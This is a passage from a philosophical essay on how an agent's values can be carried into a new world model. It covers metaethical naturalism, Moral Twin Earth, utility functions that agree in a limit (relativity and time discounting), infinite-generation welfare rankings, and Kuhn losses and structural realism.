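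Wei Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, replied that people do seem to value physical continuity. Many would refuse to enter a teleporter that scanned and destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. If they should stop caring about continuity because fundamental physics doesn't include it, they should also stop caring about pain and happiness, which aren't in fundamental physics either. Dai calls dropping one and keeping the others selective nihilism.

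A reader, Tyrrell McAllister, answered that what matters is whether a thing reduces to physics, not whether it is basic. Pain may reduce to something physical, while talk of "the same electrons" doesn't reduce to anything. This distinction is right, and Yudkowsky's rescue depends on it. But Dai pointed out a gap in the argument. Physicists have shown that continuity can't consist in keeping the same particles, but it may still consist in something else.

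Yudkowsky himself replied that continuity had survived, and still cared about it, but now located it in a chain of causes or a persisting pattern. Dai thought that people might value several kinds of continuity, and that pattern and physical continuity could be separate values. An exact copy has the same pattern as the original, so someone who values only the pattern can step into the teleporter, while someone who values an unbroken physical process should stay out, even though both accept the same physics and still value continuity.

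Another reader thought that people might not value physical continuity, since the teleporters in *Star Trek* don't seem to disturb anyone. Carl Shulman replied that viewers take the device for a shortcut through space, but would react very differently if it slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy in a vat. If Shulman is right, people's attitudes depend on the description of the process, and it is hard to say which description reveals what they really value.

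Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we understand ontological crises better. We can still drop a value later if we were wrong to keep it, but someone who discards one by mistake may live without it for so long that they can no longer recover it. This asymmetry gives us a reason for conservatism that Yudkowsky's argument lacks. But Dai's advice to wait doesn't help a person who has to decide today whether to use the teleporter.

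### The open question and natural kinds

Yudkowsky's third premise connects a fact about what things are made of with a claim about their value. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a bridge law could make that connection.

The main argument against it comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* gives a general version. Suppose someone defines goodness as a natural property N, such as doing the most for human welfare. We can then take something that everyone agrees has N and ask whether it is good. If "good" meant N, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it seems to be a real question, so "good" doesn't mean N.

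The argument applies to the people in Yudkowsky's example. "The molecules in this room are moving fast, but is that good?" is a real question, so the value of molecular motion doesn't follow from the meanings of words. But this doesn't show that molecular motion isn't good. Before the kinetic theory, "its molecules are moving fast, but is it hot?" was a real question too. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, explain that philosophers lost confidence in Moore's conclusion for this reason. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, although "water" does not mean "H₂O", and goodness might likewise be a natural property that nobody could find by analysing the word.

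*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) develops this comparison. For Boyd, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal connections with that kind tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of it. People used "water" for H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what they drank, washed in and learned about. Boyd thinks "good" works the same way. Adams (2003) explains in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that the things ethical terms pick out in Boyd's account are mostly clusters of properties that support one another.

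If Boyd is right, people who learn what goodness consists of face no crisis, because the cluster is what they have been calling "good" all along. Their new world model describes it better, and they can correct their moral beliefs as a chemist corrects beliefs about water. This is the closest metaethics comes to a Nagelian reduction of value.

But it doesn't determine what an agent will want. Boyd lists this as a challenge to moral realism: if moral judgments are ordinary factual judgments, a fully rational being could still find them irrelevant to its choices. An agent could accept that goodness is a certain cluster of properties, just as it accepts that water is H₂O, and care about neither.

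### Defining value terms by their role

Frank Jackson accepts that moral properties are natural but rejects this account of how moral words refer to them. In *On ethical naturalism and the philosophy of language*, he explains reference through a network of connected beliefs instead of causal connections. The idea goes back to Lewis's functional reduction, on which "pain" means whatever state has the typical causes and effects of pain.

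In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) apply this method to morality. They begin with *folk morality*, the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share. Some of these beliefs connect facts to moral terms, such as the belief that killing is typically wrong. Others connect moral terms to one another, such as the belief that it is always permissible to do what is best. The rest connect moral beliefs to behaviour, such as the belief that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

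The next step is to remove the moral words. A miniature morality might have three beliefs: killing is typically wrong, no act is both right and wrong, and people tend to avoid acts they believe to be wrong. Replacing "right" and "wrong" with A and B gives a new sentence: there are two properties, A and B, such that killing typically has B, no act has both, and people tend to avoid acts they believe to have B. An act is wrong if it has B, which defines wrongness without moral words. Adams describes how ethical properties are hard to define one at a time because their roles consist largely of relations to other ethical properties. Lewis's method deals with this obstacle by defining them all together.

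Value defined in this way can survive a change of world model more easily than warmth did. The agent looks for whatever plays the role of goodness in the new model, and if something does, that thing is good. No further premise is needed, because the beliefs that define the role already connect goodness with what people do. But Jackson and Pettit took that connection from people's moral beliefs rather than deriving it from the new theory of the world.

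More than one thing may also fit the role. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson assumes exactly one set of properties will fit. If folk morality demands so little that some set is sure to fit it, several sets may fit. In the miniature morality, B could be the property of causing avoidable suffering or of using a person merely as a means. Killing typically has both properties, and people tend to avoid both. Either choice makes the sentence true if A is the absence of B, but a painless deception that benefits everyone has B only on the second choice.

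A richer morality would exclude more candidates, but real moral beliefs are partly inconsistent. Jackson and Pettit therefore base their definitions on *mature* folk morality, the theory people would end up with after sorting out the conflicts. They are optimistic that careful reflection would bring people to substantial agreement. An agent that needs to translate its values now has to guess which of its present beliefs would survive that reflection.

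### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons argue that every account of this kind must fail. They start from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If one of them says "water is not H₂O", we don't disagree, because their word refers to XYZ.

Suppose our use of "good" and "right" depends on properties that a consequentialist theory describes, one that judges acts by their results. On Moral Twin Earth, people's use of the same words depends on properties that a deontological theory describes, one that gives certain duties priority over results. Both populations use the words to decide what to do and to criticize one another. On Boyd's account, our "right" and theirs should refer to different properties, as "water" refers to different substances on Earth and Twin Earth, and an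 argument between us about whether it is right to break a promise would be a misunderstanding. Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that we would really be disagreeing. If so, "right" doesn't refer to whatever natural property shapes its use.

Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, both sophisticated philosophers, disagreed about whether governments may tax people to pay for welfare. Horgan and Timmons doubt that more information or reflection would have led them to agree. If each man's moral words referred to whatever his own best theory described, the two would not have been contradicting each other, which is hard to believe.

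Role definitions face a dilemma. If the definition of "right" includes one group's whole moral theory, people with another theory are talking about something else when they use the word. If it includes only what everyone accepts, such as that right acts express equal concern and respect, it is too weak to single out one property.

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any naturalist theory it applies to, but Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that it fails against Boyd. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to show that the intuitions behind the objection are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The intuition that the two populations disagree is strong, but it could come from the fact that they want incompatible things, which alone would give them something to argue about, whatever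 their words refer to.

None of this threatens the bridge law for warmth, because "warmth" works like "water". If the inhabitants of another planet used the word for something else, we would translate it differently. The problem is with the claim that warmth is good. Suppose two agents inherit the same old values, and one now values only molecular motion while the other values whatever plays the role of temperature. Each says it has kept what was good about warmth. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the agents really disagree, and they can't resolve the disagreement by finding out which physical property each has been responding to.

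### Basic laws of value

Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Those who follow him, the *non-naturalists*, still have to connect goodness with the natural world. As Jackson and Pettit note, nearly everyone accepts that two things alike in every nonmoral respect must also be alike morally. This rules out valuing the warmth of only one of two identical rooms, but it allows valuing warmth everywhere or nowhere.

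Some non-naturalists therefore hold that there are basic laws of value, such as that pain is bad, which connect natural facts with moral ones and have no deeper explanation. J. L. Mackie thought such connections too strange to believe in. Horgan and Timmons (1992) renew this objection in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, arguing that any dependence of one kind of fact on another should have an explanation. They think there is one for the dependence of minds on bodies, but not for the dependence of objective moral facts on natural ones. The bridge law for temperature meets their standard, since Feynman's piston shows why temperature goes with molecular energy. A non-naturalist can answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that basic physical laws have no explanation either.

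If there are basic laws of value, inheritance is almost automatic. Suppose it is a law that warmth is good. Warmth in a gas is a high mean kinetic energy, so a high mean kinetic energy in a gas is good. The substitution that failed for Oedipus's wants succeeds here, because whether a thing is good in itself doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But the law might instead be that feeling warm is good, in which case eating chili peppers is as good as sitting by a fire that feels equally hot. An agent that had only ever sat by fires would have no reason to prefer one law to the other.

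## Many new utility functions agree with the old one in the limit

An agent that has only sat by fires can't tell from its old choices whether it values warmth or the feeling of warmth. A limit is more mathematically exact than a bridge law, but it also leaves such questions open, because many new utility functions can agree with the old one in the limit.

### Adding a term that vanishes

Suppose the old utility function, u₀, runs from 0 to 1, and the new world model contains a quantity λ that the old model in effect set to zero. In relativity, λ could be (v/c)². Take any function w that gives each outcome a number between −10 and 10, and let the new utility function be

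u₁ = u₀ + λw

No utility changes by more than 10λ, so u₁ tends to u₀ as λ goes to 0. The same bound holds for the expected utility of a lottery, because an average of changes can't exceed the largest of them. At 300 km/s, λ is one millionth, and no utility changes by more than 0.00001. At 0.6 of the speed of light, λ is 0.36, and a utility can change by 3.6, which is more than three times the range of u₀.

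The argument holds whatever w represents, whether a love of speed, a hatred of speed, or an interest in whether a ship carries an even number of atoms. If u₀ + λw passes the test, so does u₀ − λw. Fixing the scale by requiring two reference outcomes to keep the utilities 0 and 1 hardly helps, because this forces w to be zero at those two outcomes but doesn't constrain it at any others.

When λ is small, w can't reverse clear preferences. If the agent used to value A above B by 0.1, w can reverse that preference only where λ is above 0.005, which means at speeds above about 21,000 km/s. But if the agent was indifferent between A and B, any nonzero λ will make it prefer whichever has the higher w.

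We could require exact agreement up to some speed, which would preserve the ties, but w could then be zero up to that speed and anything beyond it. Requiring agreement in the limit excludes some functions but gives us no way to choose among the rest. For example, it excludes u₀ + w, unless w is a constant or merely rescales u₀, because w doesn't shrink with λ.

### Rival theories of gravity

Physicists have the same freedom, since a theorist can add almost anything to Newton's law of gravitation, provided the addition fades when bodies move slowly and gravity is weak. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* describes the standard way of comparing the resulting theories. The method covers metric theories, in which gravity acts on matter only through the geometry of spacetime. In nearly all of them, the first corrections to Newton's law have the same mathematical form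 and differ only in the values of ten numbers.

Two of these numbers, g and b, illustrate the comparison. g measures how strongly a mass curves the space around it, and b measures how far the gravity of several masses departs from a simple sum. General relativity sets both to 1. Newton's theory is the limit whatever their values, so we can't infer those values from its successes.

Mercury's orbit gives some information. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun slowly moves round, and *Gravitational Waves and Inspiraling Compact Binaries in Alternative Theories of Gravity* (2013) recounts that this had puzzled astronomers since 1859. After they had allowed for every Newtonian effect, 43 arcseconds a century remained unexplained. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) A metric theory that conserves energy and momentum predicts an extra shift of

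43 × (2 + 2g − b)/3 arcseconds a century

which is 43 in general relativity. But it is also 43 if g is 0.9 and b is 0.8. To exclude that theory, astronomers need another measurement. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 × (1 + g)/2 arcseconds, so general relativity predicts 1.75 and the rival about 1.66. According to *Was Einstein Right?*, observations with linked radio telescopes have confirmed the value g = 1 to within 0.0003.

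Older proposals faced the same two tests. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Félix Tisserand modified Newton's law to explain Mercury's orbit. *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* (2008) reports that a force of this kind can't explain both Mercury's orbit and the bending of light while conserving energy.

Many theories fit even these measurements. *Extended Theories of Gravity* (2011) points out that many alternatives agree with general relativity throughout the solar system but differ from it about neutron stars, black holes and the universe as a whole. Astronomers therefore look there next. They can always hope to find a case where two theories predict different observations, but agents with utility functions u₀ + λw and u₀ − λw can expect exactly the same observations everywhere.

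### Whose years count?

Sensible values can also leave room for many new utility functions, not just silly ones like an interest in even numbers of atoms. Suppose an agent discounts future benefits at 3% a year, so that a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−0.03t). The agent believes in Newton's universal time, which passes at the same rate for everyone.

Then the agent learns about relativity. A friend is leaving on a ship at 0.6 times the speed of light and will receive a benefit after ten years on the agent's calendar, which will be eight years on the friend's. If the agent counts its own years, the benefit has a weight of e^(−0.3), or 0.741. If it counts the friend's years, the weight is e^(−0.24), or 0.787. If the agent could instead give someone at home 0.76 of the same benefit today, it should do so under the first rule but not the second.

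At 300 km/s the two calendars differ by less than three minutes after ten years, and the weights by about one part in seven million. Both rules therefore have the old one as their limit. They even fit the formula above, since for small v/c the weight on the friend's calendar is approximately

e^(−0.03t) × (1 + 0.015t(v/c)²)

Here λ is (v/c)², and w is 0.015t × e^(−0.03t) for each unit of benefit. Doubling w or reversing its sign would give other rules with the same limit, though it is hard to think of a reason to adopt them.

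At least one more rule has some merit, and it uses the *spacetime interval*. Observers in relative motion agree on this interval, even though they disagree about how much time separates two events. For events t years and d light years apart, where light could travel from one to the other, the interval is √(t² − d²) years. For the friend's benefit it is √(10² − 6²) = 8 years, the same as on the friend's calendar. For a colonist on a planet six light years away, at rest relative to the agent, the interval differs from the time on the colonist's calendar.

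| Years that count | Friend on a ship at 300 km/s | Friend on a ship at 0.6 of light speed | Colonist six light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| The beneficiary's | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| The spacetime interval | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.787 |

All three rules agree about benefits on Earth, where people are always less than a tenth of a light-second apart. Over much longer distances, the rule that uses the interval has odd consequences. If the agent helps someone 440 light years away by sending a radio message, the interval between sending and arrival is zero, so the help gets full weight. The same help given to someone next door 440 years from now gets a weight of about two millionths. An agent that finds this absurd has a reason to reject the rule, but that reason doesn't come from relativity or from its old preferences.

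### What economists and philosophers have made of it

For money, the question has an answer. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, written in 1978, Krugman (2010) asks how a merchant should calculate interest on goods that travel close to the speed of light. Suppose a round trip takes 20 years by the clocks at home and 16 by those on the ship, and that interest is 3% a year. Money invested at home grows by a factor of 1.81 in 20 years, but only 1.60 in 16. A voyage that multiplies the merchant's outlay by 1.7 therefore looks profitable by the ship's clock but not by the planet's.

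The planet's clock is the right one for calculating interest, because the merchant could have bought a bond instead, and the bond's value when the ship returns doesn't depend on how much time passed on board. Krugman shows that this remains true if the merchant emigrates, as long as people travelling the other way can buy the claim to the bond.

A person's own impatience seems to work differently, since how long a wait feels depends on how much time passes for that person. Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) imagines someone who leaves a penny in a savings account, takes a very fast flight and comes home a billionaire. At 3% interest this takes about 850 years by the bank's clock, but hardly any time need pass for the traveller. The post concludes that people could lower their time preference by spending money on fuel.

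Krugman's argument doesn't extend to well-being, because there is no bond to compare it with. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) notes that we can't invest utility at a positive return as we can invest dollars. He also uses relativity to argue against discounting well-being at all. Astronauts who fly at nearly the speed of light could return millions of years from now, having hardly aged. Discounting the future would seem to justify saving fuel by not giving them enough to land safely. If we wouldn't abandon them, we need a reason to treat everyone else who will be alive then differently.

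This is a strong objection to counting the agent's years, but not to counting the astronauts', since the landing comes soon by their own calendar. Counting people's own years has trouble with Cowen's last question, though, because people who haven't been born yet have no calendar that starts when we decide, so it is unclear how many of their years to count. Cowen's own solution, not discounting at all, fails the limiting test because at everyday speeds it gives a benefit in ten years a weight of 1, while the agent's old weight was 0.741. If Cowen is right about discounting, the old value was mistaken even where Newton's physics worked, and an agent that insisted on agreement in the limit would preserve the mistake.

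A forum post, *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, presents the problem as a paradox. Two conscious but comatose patients are on spaceships that pass each other so fast that each ship's clocks run at half speed as measured from the other. As they pass, each patient receives a brain implant. After ten minutes by its own ship's clocks, the implant on the first ship causes a burst of joy, and the one on the second causes an equally strong burst of discomfort. By the first ship's clocks, the joy comes after ten minutes and the discomfort after twenty, so anyone who prefers good things early and bad things late should approve of the pair. By the second ship's clocks, the discomfort comes first, so the same person should disapprove.

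The post's author would rather give up the usual understanding of relativity than the preference, and suggests that one state of motion is truly at rest although no experiment could detect it. Several readers proposed the less drastic solution of counting the time each patient experiences. Both bursts then come after ten minutes, and observers on both ships can agree that the implants cancel out.

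This favours the beneficiary's calendar for anyone who thinks all observers should rank outcomes alike, but not every moral view requires that. Two parents who each put their own child first may have conflicting aims without either being inconsistent. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends discounting along these lines. Lloyd describes someone in a bunker who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would save the 5,000. Lloyd thinks we may have stronger duties to people close to us in time, much as we do to our families.

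Lloyd uses relativity to explain why closeness in time should matter. At any moment, an agent can affect only the events that a signal travelling no faster than light could still reach. The person in the bunker can affect nearly all the events that the people threatened in five days will be able to affect, but also seventy years of events that will be over before the others have to decide anything. Lloyd thinks this overlap creates a bond. All observers agree about which events a signal can reach, so the idea doesn't obviously depend on anyone's clock.

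Lloyd also argues that distance in space makes no difference to the duty to save. If two people are in danger at the same time, their overlaps with the agent are equal, wherever they are. But observers disagree about which events happen at the same time. When the friend's calendar on the ship shows eight years, the agent's calendar at home shows ten according to the agent, but 6.4 according to the friend. If distance never matters between events that are simultaneous for some observer, then a benefit at home in year 10 counts the same as one on the ship in its year 8, which counts the same as one at home in year 6.4. We could repeat these steps until no delay made any difference.

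In Newton's world, an agent can consistently care about when a benefit comes but not where. In relativity, it can do so only by choosing one state of motion as the standard. Lloyd could choose the agent's own, which is natural for a theory of personal duties, but then an agent's duties would depend on how fast it was moving. Lloyd mentions the objection from relativity in a footnote and leaves it for later work.

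### Singular limits

In all these examples, the new function approaches the old one smoothly, but even in physics that doesn't always happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Batterman calls a limit *singular* when the behaviour at the limit is fundamentally different from the behaviour on the way to it. He considers relativity's low-speed limit regular. He considers two other limits singular: the one from waves to rays of light, as the wavelength goes to zero, and the one from quantum to classical mechanics. Each of these has its own theory for the border region.

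Philosophers have argued most about the example of boiling water. In thermodynamics, a change of state such as boiling is a sudden jump, which appears as a break in a curve describing the water's energy. In statistical mechanics, water is a collection of N molecules, and the corresponding curve provably has no break for any finite N. The break appears only if N and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays the same. A kettle contains a finite number of molecules, about 10²⁵. Batterman concludes that reduction fails in this case.

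Drago (2020) goes further in *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories* and holds that a singular limit separates two different kinds of mathematics and makes the theories on either side incommensurable. Drago finds such limits between most of the theories that physicists connect in this way. But the physicist Michael Berry, who did much to draw attention to singular limits, considers them compatible with reduction.

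Jeremy Butterfield, John Norton, Patricia Palacios and many other philosophers reply that nearly the same behaviour appears before the limit. For example, the function tanh(Nx) rises from −1 to 1 as x passes through zero. With N = 10, most of the rise takes place between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. With N = 10²⁵, the same part of the rise takes place between x = −10⁻²⁵ and x = 10⁻²⁵. The curve is still unbroken, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. Norton adds that we can use the broken curve as an approximate description of the real one without supposing that there is an infinite kettle.

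This seems right about boiling water, although Sorin Bangu has defended Batterman by distinguishing data from the phenomena scientists infer from them. If the steep curve fits every measurement, statistical mechanics has recovered what was successful in thermodynamics, and Drago's incommensurability doesn't follow. But the reply relies on a margin of error, within which a very steep rise is equivalent to a jump. It is less clear what margin of error an agent should allow in its preferences.

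### Futures that never end

Suppose an agent wants to maximize the total welfare of all generations and believes there will be finitely many. Then it learns that there will be infinitely many. If enough of them live well, the total is infinite whatever the agent does, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer one act to another. Nick Bostrom has called this problem "infinitarian paralysis".

One remedy is to discount each generation's welfare by a factor δ slightly below 1, which makes the totals finite, and then to let δ go to 1. Consider two futures, in which the generations' welfare is

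1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

With δ = 0.97, the first future is worth about 16.92 and the second about 16.41. With δ = 0.9999, both are worth about 5,000, and the first is ahead by about half a unit. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) gives the exact difference as 1/(1 + δ), which tends to 1/2 as δ approaches 1. The difference is always positive, so the first future is better at every discount factor below 1.

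Without discounting, the two futures look equally good. Each contains infinitely many generations at 1 and infinitely many at 0, and swapping the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on turns one future into the other. An impartial agent shouldn't care about the order. If the futures are equally good at the limit, then the limit is singular, because a strict preference becomes indifference there.

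The reply that worked for kettles doesn't work here. The difference does shrink as a share of the total, from 3% when δ is 0.97 to 0.01% when it is 0.9999, but an agent choosing between the futures needs to know which total is larger, and that never changes. Half a unit also matters in practice. To make up for delaying the first future by one generation, the agent would have to give the generation inserted at the start a welfare of exactly 1/2.

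Economists disagree about the verdict at the limit. Some have proposed principles of impartiality that allow infinitely many swaps, which makes the two futures equally good. Others have noticed that such principles conflict with two plausible rules. *Strong Pareto* requires that a future be better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. *Stationarity* requires that adding the same first generation to two futures leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose 1, 0, 1, 0, … is exactly as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …. By Stationarity, we can put a 0 in front of both, so 0, 1, 0, 1, … is exactly as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. It follows that 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is also exactly as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But the first generation is better off in 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and every other generation is equally well off, so Strong Pareto requires that future to be better.

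Jonsson and Voorneveld keep the two rules and rank futures by the limit of the discounted differences, an approach they call *limit-discounted utilitarianism*. It is impartial in a weaker sense, since swapping any two generations makes no difference. Two older criteria add up welfare generation by generation without discounting. Under *overtaking*, one future is at least as good as another if, from some generation onward, its running total is never lower. Under *catching up*, its total may stay lower, as long as the shortfall approaches zero.

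All three agree with ordinary addition when two futures differ for only finitely many generations, as the agent used to believe they did. When the futures differ for infinitely many generations, the three can disagree.

| First future | Second future | Overtaking | Catching up | Limit-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | First is better | First is better | First is better |
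| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.3, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | No ranking | No ranking | First is better |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | First is better | Equal | Equal |
| 1 for generations 2, 4, 8, 16, …, otherwise 0 | The same, one generation later | First is better | First is better | Equal |

We might exclude overtaking because of the third row, where both futures have a total of 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld's earlier paper, *Utilitarianism for infinite utility streams*, required a ranking to match total utility wherever the total has a clear meaning. It also discusses a second requirement, which goes back to the economist William Brock. If one future is better when we cut both off after n generations, for every large enough n, it must also be at least as good when we don't cut them off. Both are in effect correspondence requirements. Catching up and limit-discounted utilitarianism satisfy both, along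 with Strong Pareto, stationarity and impartiality between any two generations, but they still disagree in the last row.

Jonsson and Voorneveld settle the matter by adding the principle that a generation inserted at the start makes up for the delay it causes if its welfare equals the average over all generations. Together with Strong Pareto and a rule that only the differences between two futures matter, this principle determines the ranking of any two futures whose differences have a finite sum or eventually repeat in a cycle. They can partly derive the principle from the other rules, but in the last row the average is zero and catching up treats even an uncompensated delay as a loss.

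Even this ranking can't compare some futures. Suppose welfare is 0 for generations 1 to 3, 6 to 11, 24 to 47, 120 to 239 and so on, in blocks that begin at the factorials, and 1 for everyone else. Delaying this future by one generation, with a new first generation at welfare 0.9, is an improvement only when the future's discounted average is below 0.9. As δ approaches 1, that average keeps swinging between 0.75 and 1, so the answer keeps changing and has no limit.

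A forum post, *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, reports a later result by Jonsson, that limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare any two sequences that arise from repeated choices among finitely many options. This can't be true of all such sequences, because those in the last example use only the levels 0, 0.9 and 1 and still can't be compared. It is true of the cyclical futures that a fixed rule with a limited memory would produce in a predictable world, and an agent may not need to compare any others in practice. Nobody can write down a ranking that covers every pair of futures, satisfies Strong Pareto and is impartial between any two generations. Mathematicians can prove that such rankings exist, but the proof depends on the axiom of choice, which gives no way to construct them.

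Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan considered worlds whose places or people, unlike generations, may have no natural order. On one of their proposals, one world is better than another if any finite group of places can be enlarged until the first world's total is ahead by some fixed amount, and it stays at least that far ahead however the group grows from there. This rule agrees with addition in finite worlds but leaves many infinite worlds unranked. Amanda Askell later showed that incomparability between infinite worlds is everywhere if we accept Strong Pareto for people, transitivity, and two principles about rearranging who lives which life.

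An agent also has to decide whether its old utility function added up value over days or over lives. Number the people in an infinite world 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that on day n the first n people suffer and everyone else is happy. On every day, finitely many people suffer and infinitely many are happy. Yet each person has only finitely many happy days and then suffers forever. Compared with the same world with happiness and suffering swapped, this one is better if we add up the days and worse if we add up the lives. With finitely many people and days, the two sums are always equal. Hayden Wilkinson argues that we can't in general treat a world as better both whenever every region of space and time is better and whenever every person's life is better. He chooses regions, because rankings based on people would leave too many realistic cases undecided.

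## How much of the old values may be corrected or lost

An agent that adds up welfare over both days and lives must give up one of those sums if it learns that the world is infinite. Scientists also give things up when they replace a theory. They correct its laws, and sometimes they decide that the things it described never existed. They usually have evidence that the change was an improvement, but an agent that revises or drops an old value needs some other justification.

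### What scientific revolutions lose

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a new theory solves more problems than the old one but leaves scientists unable to explain some things they could explain before. Philosophers call these lost explanations *Kuhn losses*. One of Kuhn's examples involves phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists thought every metal contained. This explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists lost this explanation when they accepted Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen. Physicists had little to replace it until about 1900, when they began to attribute the common properties of metals to freely moving electrons.

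Post denied that new theories lose any of their predecessors' successes, except perhaps in quantum mechanics. Hartmann objects that Post considers history only from the winners' point of view, since defenders of the losing theory could point to successes that the new one couldn't match.

Saunders, who sides with Post, admits in *To What Physics Corresponds* that we need a value judgment to decide which losses are significant. One example is the loss of the *equant*, a point away from the centre of a planet's circle from which its motion looks uniform. Ptolemy introduced it to let the planets speed up and slow down, and Copernicus removed it. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, counts the equant among the mechanisms that astronomers lost, but Copernicus came to see its removal as his greatest contribution to astronomy because it restored the ancient ideal of uniform circular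 motion.

Physicists can leave a disagreement like this unsettled and go on comparing predictions. But an agent deciding which of its old values are significant uses its own values to judge them, and after the change it will judge by the new ones. Saunders later conceded a little more in *Structural Realism, Again*, a reply to a critic, insisting that "something must be ceded to Kuhn" by anyone who can't answer his concrete examples.

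### Successful theories about things that don't exist

Laudan listed a dozen theories that worked well in their day although their central terms, as far as we can now judge, refer to nothing. These terms include phlogiston, the ether, the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, the vital forces of physiology and *caloric*, a fluid that scientists once identified with heat. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms do refer to something, there were half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not.

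Nobody knows how to check that ratio, because it depends on what counts as one theory and what counts as success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Mizrahi collected 124 theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of those 40 and had abandoned only 15%. But scientists may not have had time to replace the more recent ones. A few real cases are enough to show that a theory can succeed without describing anything that exists.

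Laudan also argued that a new theory can't contain an old one as a limiting case if the new theory lacks the old one's objects. Nineteenth-century physicists had laws about the density of the ether, for example. No limit of relativity yields those laws, because relativity has no such quantity. A utility function is undefined in an ontological crisis for the same reason. Laudan concluded that requiring new theories to keep the old objects would freeze science in its present state.

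Laudan even rejected the milder demand that a new theory explain why the old one succeeded. If the new theory is simpler and has more confirmed predictions, scientists should prefer it even without that explanation. If it has fewer confirmed predictions, they should reject it even if it explains the old theory's success. This seems right for theories, because confirmed predictions can decide between them. An agent choosing between utility functions can't count confirmed predictions, so it needs an explanation of where its old values were right or wrong more than a physicist needs one for an old theory.

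In 1989 John Worrall answered Laudan with *structural realism*, reviving an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré that the objects of a successful theory may disappear, but its mathematical structure survives. Worrall's main example is Fresnel's theory of light. According to Fresnel's equations, when light hits glass head-on, the reflected wave is (n − 1)/(n + 1) times as strong as the incoming one, where n, the factor by which glass slows light down, is about 1.5. This ratio is 0.2, and because brightness depends on the square of a wave's strength, the glass reflects 4% of the light. Fresnel thought the wave was a vibration of the ether. In Maxwell's theory it is a vibration of the electromagnetic field, but the equation is the same. Structural realists conclude that we can learn only how unobservable things are related, not what they are.

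The mathematician Max Newman had already found a problem with this kind of view in 1928. If a theory fits the observations and otherwise claims only that some unobservable things stand in relations with a certain structure, that claim is true whenever there are enough things, because we can always group them in a way that has the structure. An agent that valued only the structure of a happy family could therefore find it in a heap of pebbles. To avoid this, the agent would have to specify which relations matter, and then it would no longer be valuing structure alone.

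The philosopher Kyle Stanford also objects that when we look for the part of an old theory that made it successful, we tend to choose the part we still believe, so our method guarantees that we will find the successful part has survived. Stathis Psillos replies that we can often identify the successful part without using the new theory. In the case of Mercury, astronomers had used Newton's theory to attribute 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in its orbit to the pull of the other planets. Einstein accepted this success and therefore insisted on recovering Newton's law of attraction as a limiting case of his own theory.

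Stanford's objection is more serious for values. Someone who has just become a utilitarian, and so judges acts by their effect on total welfare, will probably think that concern for welfare was the sound part of their old morality. To test this, they would need a list of sound old judgments that they had drawn up without using the new theory, comparable to the 531 arcseconds.

### Schurz's correspondence theorem

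Gerhard Schurz thinks that parts of successful theories survive for a systematic reason. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, presents a theorem with four premises:

1. The old and new theories share a vocabulary for describing experiments, and both apply to at least two kinds of experiment.
2. The old theory has a theoretical concept, F, that experimenters can detect in each kind of experiment. They can therefore use the result of one kind to predict the result of another.
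3. The new theory yields all the same predictions, and it needs theoretical concepts of its own to do so.
4. In neither theory can we infer from a thing's nature which experiments people will perform on it.

It follows that the new theory contains a concept G such that, in these experiments, a thing has F if and only if it has G. The argument relies on the shared empirical success in premise 3, and premise 1 provides the common language for stating that success.

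Damp air rusts iron but leaves gold unchanged, and hydrochloric acid dissolves iron but not gold. Phlogiston chemists explained both differences by saying that iron gives up its phlogiston easily, so a chemist who had seen a metal rust could predict what acid would do to it. Observations of rusting don't support that prediction by themselves, so any new theory that yields it must include some property of metals that links the two experiments. In modern chemistry, this property is how readily a metal gives up electrons. Within these experiments, giving up phlogiston easily and giving up electrons readily describe the same metals, those that rust in air and dissolve in acid.

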